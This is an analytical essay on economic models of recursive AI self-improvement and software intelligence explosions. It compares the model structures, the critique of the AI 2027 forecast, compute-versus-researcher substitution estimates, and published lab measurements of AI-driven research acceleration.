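Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the labour the chips supply, measured in researchers, and L is the number of human researchers. When there is so little AI labour per automated task that people are more productive helping with those tasks, R is L + X. The table applies this to an imaginary company with 1,000 researchers.

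| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour (researchers) | Total research effort (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 92,500 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 926,000 |

A hundredfold gain in efficiency alone raises research effort about eightfold. Further gains would add little, because people still do a tenth of the tasks and this limits total effort to 100,000. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slow parts of a process come to dominate its cost as the other parts get cheaper.

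In this example, a gain in capability alone barely raises effort, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the number of automated researchers stays the same. With both gains together, effort rises 84-fold.

Over time, each kind of progress has its own returns:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

For each 1 percent improvement in AI technology, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The returns to efficiency, r_E, correspond to r in the one-equation model. The returns to capability, r_C, are the number of times the limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. An explosion requires both r_E and r_C to be above 1, and the smaller one determines the long-run acceleration.

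This changes two results of the one-equation model. First, returns to efficiency above 1 are no longer enough for an explosion. Of Tadepalli's draws, 56 percent meet the efficiency condition, but only 49 percent meet both conditions. Second, full automation is no longer necessary. People always keep some tasks in this model, but an explosion can still occur if the share they keep shrinks fast enough. An analyst can therefore use the speed of automation, which is partly observable today, instead of guessing when automation will be complete.

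The model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. It treats AI that is better than the best human at a task only as more efficient at that task, so the objection about the students applies again within each task. Tadepalli admits this, but finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's "apple-picking" model, also from 2026, keeps only half of this structure. AI can pick apples up to a certain height, which represents its capability, but there are always plenty of AI pickers, so efficiency never limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the model for the common informal observation that AI working alone on an algorithm makes quick gains but soon runs into diminishing returns.

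Their own paper shows how uneven automation could produce a brief spurt of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 1 to 0.505, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. However much that process improves, the total gain cannot exceed a factor of two. The early months could look like the start of an explosion, so studies that test for acceleration should do so over the whole run.

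Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Because only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while the economy hardly changes.

### Research taste

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. It runs from the present to superintelligence and uses the same formulas throughout, but different parts of them matter in each of three stages.

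The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding work. To estimate when this AI will arrive, the model extrapolates the trend in AI's time horizon, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

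That last adjustment is a choice about the shape of a curve. With a steady exponential instead, and Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034.

The next stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The final stage ends when AI reaches superintelligence, which here means that its lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

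Once coding is automated, a company can implement more experiments than its chips can run, so faster coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project calls an acceleration from better taste alone a "taste-only singularity", which happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. A model that includes taste can therefore produce an explosion even when computing power for experiments is scarce, whereas that shortage might prevent one in a model where AI contributes only more labour.

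Taste is hard to measure, though, and nobody has a long record of AI systems choosing experiments at a frontier laboratory. The estimate starts from how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, then assumes a speed of improvement based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

The model lets the supply of chips grow, unlike a purely software-based one. But it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, uses his judgement to correct for such gaps. He got a 43 percent chance from the model that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years, and raised it to 60 percent, largely because the model omits hardware and economic automation. The correction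 is reasonable, but it means that a large part of the published forecast comes from judgement rather than the model's equations.

### How the AI 2027 forecast moved

The earlier timelines model shows how much results can depend on a model's structure. The team published it with *AI 2027* in April 2025 to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI as productive as a company whose coders all matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

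The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, starting from 15-minute tasks at an 80 percent success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to steady doubling and roughly 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. They then sped up every curve, including the steady one, to account for AI's help with research.

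In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique based on a reading of the code. It mainly criticised the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, infinitely many fit into 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by early 2029 even without the extra speed-up, and would do so from a starting horizon of a billionth of a second. The forecasters had sampled many parameters but fixed the 10 percent reduction.

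The accelerating curve also weakened the effect of the parameters that did vary. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, and another thought ten years, which is 80 times as long. With steady doubling, and leaving out the extra speed-up, that disagreement changes the forecast by 28 months, compared with less than eight on the accelerating curve. A sensitivity analysis on that curve alone would have suggested that the required time horizon hardly mattered.

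The critic also showed that the data did little to narrow the range of forecasts. METR's graph had 11 data points, and two accelerating curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

Two further criticisms concerned the model's internal consistency. First, the formula for the research speed-up, run backwards, implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. Second, the write-up presented the team's preferred method alongside a curve fitted to scores on a research-engineering benchmark, but the simulation for that method used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve.

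Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several mistakes, promised corrections and awarded the critic $500. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better forecast. They first wrote that the criticism would not move their overall median much, but later amended their reply to say that it might. The critic also thought the model had too many parts for so little data, while Lifland wanted to include a best guess for every factor that mattered.

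The reply is right that the critique did not rule out 2027 and that its author offered no rival date. But the critique showed that the early dates depended more on the choice of curve than on METR's measurements. Its author advised looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, which is also the aim of exploratory modelling.

By December 2025, the new model had moved the team's median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says that the modelling changes shifted its views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. The table breaks down that five-year difference.

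| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Revised parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The two-year item has several causes. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast from then on, which is equivalent to setting β, the rate at which ideas run out, to zero. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before the milestone, partly because of a programming error and partly because of how it filled in values between the present and the milestone. So not all of the five years came from a deliberate change of structure. But sampling could not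 have revealed the missing diminishing returns or experiments, because the old model had no parameter for either.

The revision also affected takeoff. In the old model's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated. In the new model's median case, with better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long, so progress no longer accelerates without more chips or better coding.

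### Chips and the rest of the economy

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the stock of chips grew and AI took over tasks in both hardware and software research. "Effective compute" was training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The central uncertainty was how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. Davidson estimated the effective compute required for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain.

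With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than the settings assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the settings brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. New data moved the date by around a decade while the equations stayed the same, the reverse of what happened with *AI 2027*. An analyst cannot know in advance whether the parameter values or the model's structure will matter more.

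GATE, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, keeps much of this design and adds a model of the whole economy, in which gains from automation can pay for more investment in AI. Its median settings give 2034. It is useful for questions about investment and growth before full automation. Both models continue past full automation, but neither team claims its model handles that period well, so neither model should be the only basis for a study of the final phase.

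A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives a general condition for feedback between sectors. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI companies and the economy. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. In their version, progress accelerates by itself if three channels add up to more than 1:

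- the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and AI finds better algorithms
- growth that pays for more training compute and data
- growth that pays for more computing power for research, both to run experiments and to run AI researchers

The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues covers only the software loop. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise research effort by 15 percent. Even a generous reading of a survey of Anthropic's engineers gives only 9 percent per point since early 2025, about 0.6 of the strength the loop needs, although they expect the effect to grow. If the two economic channels together contributed more than the remaining 0.4, the whole system would accelerate even though its software could not do so alone.

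Nobody has good estimates of those channels yet, and they work more slowly than software because factories and power plants take time to build. Adding the economy to a model could therefore change its result from "no explosion" to "an explosion" without shortening the fastest takeoffs. A company's own revenue can pay for chips sooner than growth in the whole economy can, so a modeller may want to include that smaller loop even in a study of the next few years.

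Chips also enter in a way that could stop a software explosion altogether. Most models assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. With T fixed, capability can then rise as long as the algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. If T is 1,000 in suitable units, capability stops rising at one million, when A reaches 1,000. Under the usual assumption, capability would reach one billion when A reached one million.

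Some evidence supports the alternative. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older systems with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest scale. Tadepalli reports their finding that, of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different ones. The historical record fits both explanations, so the analyst has to run the model under each.

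### Delays and links between laboratories

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a delay much like Ord's generation time into its equations. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It equals the boost that better AI gives to research, times the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes σ for that last rate, not for the elasticity of substitution.) The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

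In the basic version, extra money and researchers speed up progress but do not change the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that AI research is self-sustaining, and a system that has just crossed the threshold can look quite ordinary.

As in Ord's account, cycle length limits the pace. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers are at work.

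Burtsev then links several laboratories. Suppose two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.2, so they amplify each other's progress although neither could sustain it alone. A model of a single leading company would not include this effect.

Burtsev compares several scenarios, using values chosen for illustration. In one, three laboratories share little, and the first superintelligence arrives 6.1 years after the first human-level AI. In another, laboratories with weaker internal loops share a lot, and the gap is 2.8 years despite a fifth less research effort. Because the values are illustrative, these durations are neither forecasts nor evidence that openness would shorten a real takeoff. But the comparison shows that a study of publication rules or export controls needs a parameter for how quickly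 one laboratory's advances reach another.

### Running more than one structure

A takeoff study should run at least two model structures and report where their results differ. Kokotajlo's December 2025 comments on the new model support this. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed to arrive within a year, and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters.

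Models used to test a policy should differ on something the policy affects. In Tadepalli's model, capping efficiency progress is a possible way to prevent an explosion, and at the central estimates the cap would have to lower efficiency returns by only about 6 percent. But the model leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's model. A study that used only Tadepalli's equations could find that the cap succeeds in every run, even if the remaining danger came from something the equations omit. Testing the cap in both models would show whether it still works when research taste can improve despite it.

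The comparison is fair only if both models have the same start and end points and reproduce the same recent history. Shared parameters, such as the returns to research, should take the same value in each pair of runs, after conversion if the definitions differ. Any difference in the results then comes from the equations rather than from random sampling of the parameters.

It is more useful to report which policy does better under each model structure, and which assumption is responsible when the ranking changes, than to average the results. If one model gives a takeoff of ten months and the other gives no takeoff, the average describes neither result. If the same policy does better under both structures, the decision-maker doesn't need to settle which structure is right.

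Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they derive from the same equation. Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues, Davidson's 2023 model and GATE all use some version of Jones's growth equation, so they could all be wrong in the same way. A model built around delays, such as Burtsev's or Ord's, is a better choice for a second model than another variation on Jones's.

Each extra structure adds parameters, and the critic of *AI 2027* was right that scarce data cannot be used to estimate many of them, which is a reason to keep each model small. Two models with five parameters each, one with a limit on experiments and one without, make the disagreement easier to see than a single model with thirty parameters in which the limit is one setting among many.

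## Tying the model's variables to measurements

Running any of these models requires numbers, but the central variable in Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology, has no unit and can't be looked up the way wages or chip prices can. Data can therefore determine only some of the model's parameters.

### What the data can identify

Suppose one analyst measures AI technology on a scale A and another uses a scale B, equal to A squared. Both scales rank AI systems in the same order, so no observation could show that one is correct. But a 1 percent rise in B is only about a 0.5 percent rise in A, so the second analyst gets half the value for η, the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 percent gain in technology. μ (the same measure for capability) and β (how quickly ideas run out) also halve. Only ratios such as η/β are the same on both scales.

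Tadepalli therefore rewrites both explosion conditions as ratios of growth rates that people can observe. As in Jones's equation, steady growth in research effort makes technology grow λ/β times as fast as effort. Efficiency then grows η times as fast as technology, and the share of research that only people can do shrinks μ times as fast. With g_R for the growth rate of research effort, the two returns become:

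r_E = λη/β = g_E / g_R

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) = g_H / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_H is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, and σ is still the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Both ratios must be above 1 for an explosion.

The ratios can show whether progress would speed up, but they do not determine λ, the exponent for duplicated work, so expressing the result in months requires a separate assumption about λ.

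The method also relies on a period when people did nearly all the research, so that researcher numbers can stand in for research effort, but that period has ended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent activity for every human workday. Before June, agents had still worked fewer total hours than people. Applying the formula to 2026 data and counting only staff would understate the growth in effort and overstate the returns.

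### Efficiency returns

Tadepalli's central estimate of r_E is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Both rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that an explosion requires.

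The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The first in the table gets half the weight because it is the only one about the computing power needed to run AI, which determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support. The other three get a sixth each.

| What the estimate measures | Growth in efficiency (log points per year) | r_E if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
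| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| The part of training gains that does not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The preferred estimate is also the most indirect. It comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, corrected for cheaper hardware. Without any correction, the price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The staff figures cover OpenAI and other frontier laboratories since late 2022, so the two parts of the ratio come from different organisations and periods.

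The measure of research effort in the denominator matters just as much, even with the same evidence about efficiency. If computing power for experiments counts as a research input, effort grows by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, and r_E falls to 0.80. If effort is measured by the number of research and engineering staff in the whole sector, which grows by about 23 percent a year, r_E rises to 4.4.

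Cunningham and colleagues make the same kind of calculation with a broader definition of effort. They average the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending, and estimate that effort and training efficiency both triple each year, which gives returns of 1. They leave out laboratories' spending on running AI for research because they found no data on it. This may be the fastest-changing input, since OpenAI, in a statement they quote, says the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

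### From time horizon to automated research

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows every AI research task and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizon in four steps.

1. Put research tasks in order of how long a skilled person needs for them.
2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
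3. Count tasks by working hours, so that one ten-hour task weighs as much as ten one-hour tasks.
4. Assume that the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k).

Tadepalli's estimate of k, the tail index, is 1.31. Each time the horizon doubles, the share of work that only people can do falls to 2^(−1.31), or 40 percent, of its previous value. If people still have to do half of all research when the horizon is four hours, their share falls to 20 percent at eight hours, 8 percent at sixteen and 3 percent at thirty-two.

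METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of it to software. The share of research that only people can do therefore shrinks at this rate:

g_H = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16

This is a fall of about 69 percent a year. For σ, Tadepalli borrows the value 0.61 from GATE, because nobody has estimated it for AI research. The capability returns are then:

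r_C = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.47

Tadepalli reports 3.45, using unrounded inputs. The human share would need to shrink by only about 29 percent a year for r_C to stay above 1, so the estimate could be badly wrong and still meet the condition.

### Weak points in the time-horizon method

The distribution of task lengths comes from a benchmark rather than a laboratory's work. It is based on 96 tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, which is the range that determines k, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale of messiness, and none scores above 8. The sample includes nothing comparable to a research project that runs for months and changes direction twice.

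Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Using real issues from open-source software projects raises k to 1.87 and r_C to about 4.9, but METR had asked the projects' developers for issues that would take at most two hours.

The horizon's growth may also be specific to the benchmark. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, points out that METR's tasks are mostly about coding, which laboratories focus on. Broader evidence partly addresses this concern. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The choice of period still matters, because the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, and using that slower trend would lower r_C to 2.3.

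Newer models have also exceeded the benchmark's range. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, although METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Anthropic's analysis of real use in November 2025, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, found that when software called Claude directly, it succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks under one hour and about 45 percent of tasks over five hours. If only length mattered, the success rate would drop much more sharply. The length at which Claude succeeded half the time was 3.5 hours in this setting and about 19 hours in the chat application, where people can correct it along the way. However, users chose these tasks, and Claude itself estimated their lengths and outcomes.

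OpenAI's records show the same dependence on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This makes the current level of automation ambiguous, but r_C depends only on how fast the horizon grows, so the horizons with and without human help give the same r_C if they double equally fast.

Failures on short tasks are a more serious problem. Tadepalli supports the sharp cut-off with a model by Ord in which AI has the same chance of failing during each minute of human task time. In that model, AI still fails at some short tasks, and doubling the horizon only halves those failures. If people have to redo the failed work, the share of work they do eventually shrinks by 50 percent per doubling instead of 60, and r_C drops to about 2.6.

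The last weak point is the 46 percent attributed to software. It comes from an estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms improved by 1.27 log points a year while training compute grew by 1.50. Dividing 1.27 by the total of 2.77 gives 0.46. This assumes that the effects of software and compute add independently, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they interact, since algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The software share could therefore be lower with a fixed stock of chips, but it would have to fall to 0.13 to bring r_C below 1 if nothing else changed.

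Errors in more than one input are more serious than an error in one. If k is 0.52 and tasks cannot substitute for each other (σ = 0), r_C is about 0.5.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

Tadepalli's ratios leave out the computing power that experiments need. If AI multiplies the research workforce while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress depends on whether the extra researchers can make up for the lack of extra experiments, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

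*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which is also called σ but is different from the σ between tasks. If this elasticity is above 1, researchers can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort however many researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

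The estimate of σ, which measures how easily a company can substitute computing power for employees, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily make this substitution will buy much more computing power per employee. The strength of this response gives σ.

The result depends on what counts as the research input:

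- **Total research compute.** The input is the number of calculations available for research. Their price fell steeply relative to wages and companies bought far more of them per employee, so σ is 2.58.
- **Near-frontier experiments.** The input is research compute divided by the compute of the company's main training runs. A tenfold larger frontier model makes each experiment ten times as demanding. By this definition, experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

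A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the second result effectively means that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. If the two inputs start out equally important and the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while chips stay fixed, research effort rises about 330-fold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0.

The data are not enough to choose between the definitions because Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute. A news report put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. Under the second definition, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, as they acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit of that version is weak evidence for it.

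The one-to-three ratio of experiment compute to training compute is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, since the regression uses changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant.

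There is a case for each version. Total research compute has better data behind it, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Wages and headcounts are also partly guesswork, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A takeoff study therefore has to run both versions, and it should not average the two values of σ because they belong to different definitions.

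### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Companies have begun to publish measurements of things outsiders previously had to guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a measurement of the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it.

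Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that AI led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI did not work fully on its own in any of the categories.

This is close to the variable Tadepalli needs, and it allows a rough check on the time-horizon method. The share of work that AI did not lead fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months, equivalent to a 44 percent decline per year. The time-horizon method implies a 92 percent decline per year when training compute is also growing. Using Anthropic's slower rate in the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, gives an r_C of about 0.8, which is below the threshold.

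That figure deserves little confidence because it rests on two data points from one company. Adoption may lag behind what AI can do, and the Pareto assumption covers only the long tasks that remain late in the process. Still, it shows that the comfortable 3.45 depends on how one measures automation. Anthropic could improve the check by publishing the ratings for each category, but so far it has released only totals. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's own work carries risks.

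OpenAI's figures measure activity. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and researchers who run experiments were each running more than at any time since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown, so the extra experiments may not be due to AI. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

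Controlled studies have measured how AI affects productivity, though not in frontier research. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source developers, and tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers from the original group and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

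People report larger gains than these experiments found. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This difference matters for a takeoff model because a researcher who finishes more low-priority tasks has not advanced the research by the same factor.

The Decoder reported that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in output from the AI model Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its earlier surveys, and recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options.

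Even a correct figure for individual productivity would not give the speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement is partly about σ again, because faster researchers help less if they spend the saved time waiting for chips.

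METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress itself. Over 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys. Its main estimate is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express quotes the 1.9 figure in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

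The estimate varies with the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster,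 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A doubled pace of efficiency growth does not prove that r is above 1, even if AI caused the whole increase. Suppose efficiency growth doubled from 0.92 to 1.84 log points a year. Dividing the new rate by the old growth in staff gives returns of 2.1. But if research effort, including AI agents, grew fivefold over the same year, the ratio would be only 1.14. The formula also assumes steady growth, which no longer holds once progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

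### Experiments that could narrow the gaps

Much of this uncertainty comes from trying to infer cause and effect from company histories in which staff, chips and algorithms all grew together. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for a different approach in the title of a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe three designs for measuring how well researchers can replace computing power:

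- A laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compares their progress. This is the most direct test and the most expensive.
- The laboratory varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which costs less.
- Managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice of both. This is cheapest, but it measures opinions.

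The size of the change matters. The table shows how much research effort would rise if researchers and computing power started out equally important.

| Change in a team's resources | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers, same computing power | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | No change |
| Ten times the researchers, same computing power | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | No change |
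| Twice of both | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Doubling the number of researchers barely distinguishes σ = 2.58 from σ = 0.5, although an explosion is possible only at σ = 2.58. A tenfold increase distinguishes them clearly. Few companies could hire ten times as many people for a trial, but they could run ten times as many AI agents, so the second design may be more informative as well as cheaper. However, it measures how well current AI replaces experiments, and later systems may be better at this.

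None of these designs settles whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do. To find out, laboratories would have to test the same algorithmic improvements at several scales and publish how often the small-scale results predicted the large-scale ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would also show how much past software progress depended on larger training runs.

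They also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. A laboratory could assign some researchers its newest model and others the previous one. Everyone would still have an AI, so researchers would have less reason to avoid the trial than participants in METR's studies, who had to do half the tasks without one.

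## Setting a range for each parameter

The efficiency returns come out anywhere between 0.10 and 4.4, depending on the data and the measure of effort. A study that used only the central estimate of 1.07 would ignore nearly all of this disagreement. One that used every published number would mix measurements of different things. Six steps lead from a collection of estimates to a usable range:

1. List the published estimates with their data, methods and intervals.
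2. Check that each one measures the quantity in the model, and convert or drop those that don't.
3. Choose a lower and an upper bound, each backed by a source or an argument.
4. Choose how to spread the draws between the bounds, or use the range alone and make no claim about likelihood.
5. Check whether the value of one parameter restricts the value of another.
6. Write down the reasons, including the reason for leaving an estimate out.

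### Published estimates of r

Tadepalli lists several estimates of r, the returns to software research. The lowest comes from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range without a central value. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

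| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Interval | Kind of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 95%, derived from a standard error |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 95% of draws |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Range chosen for sampling |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 90% |
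| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 90% |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times and growth of inputs | None | 1–4 | Stated range |

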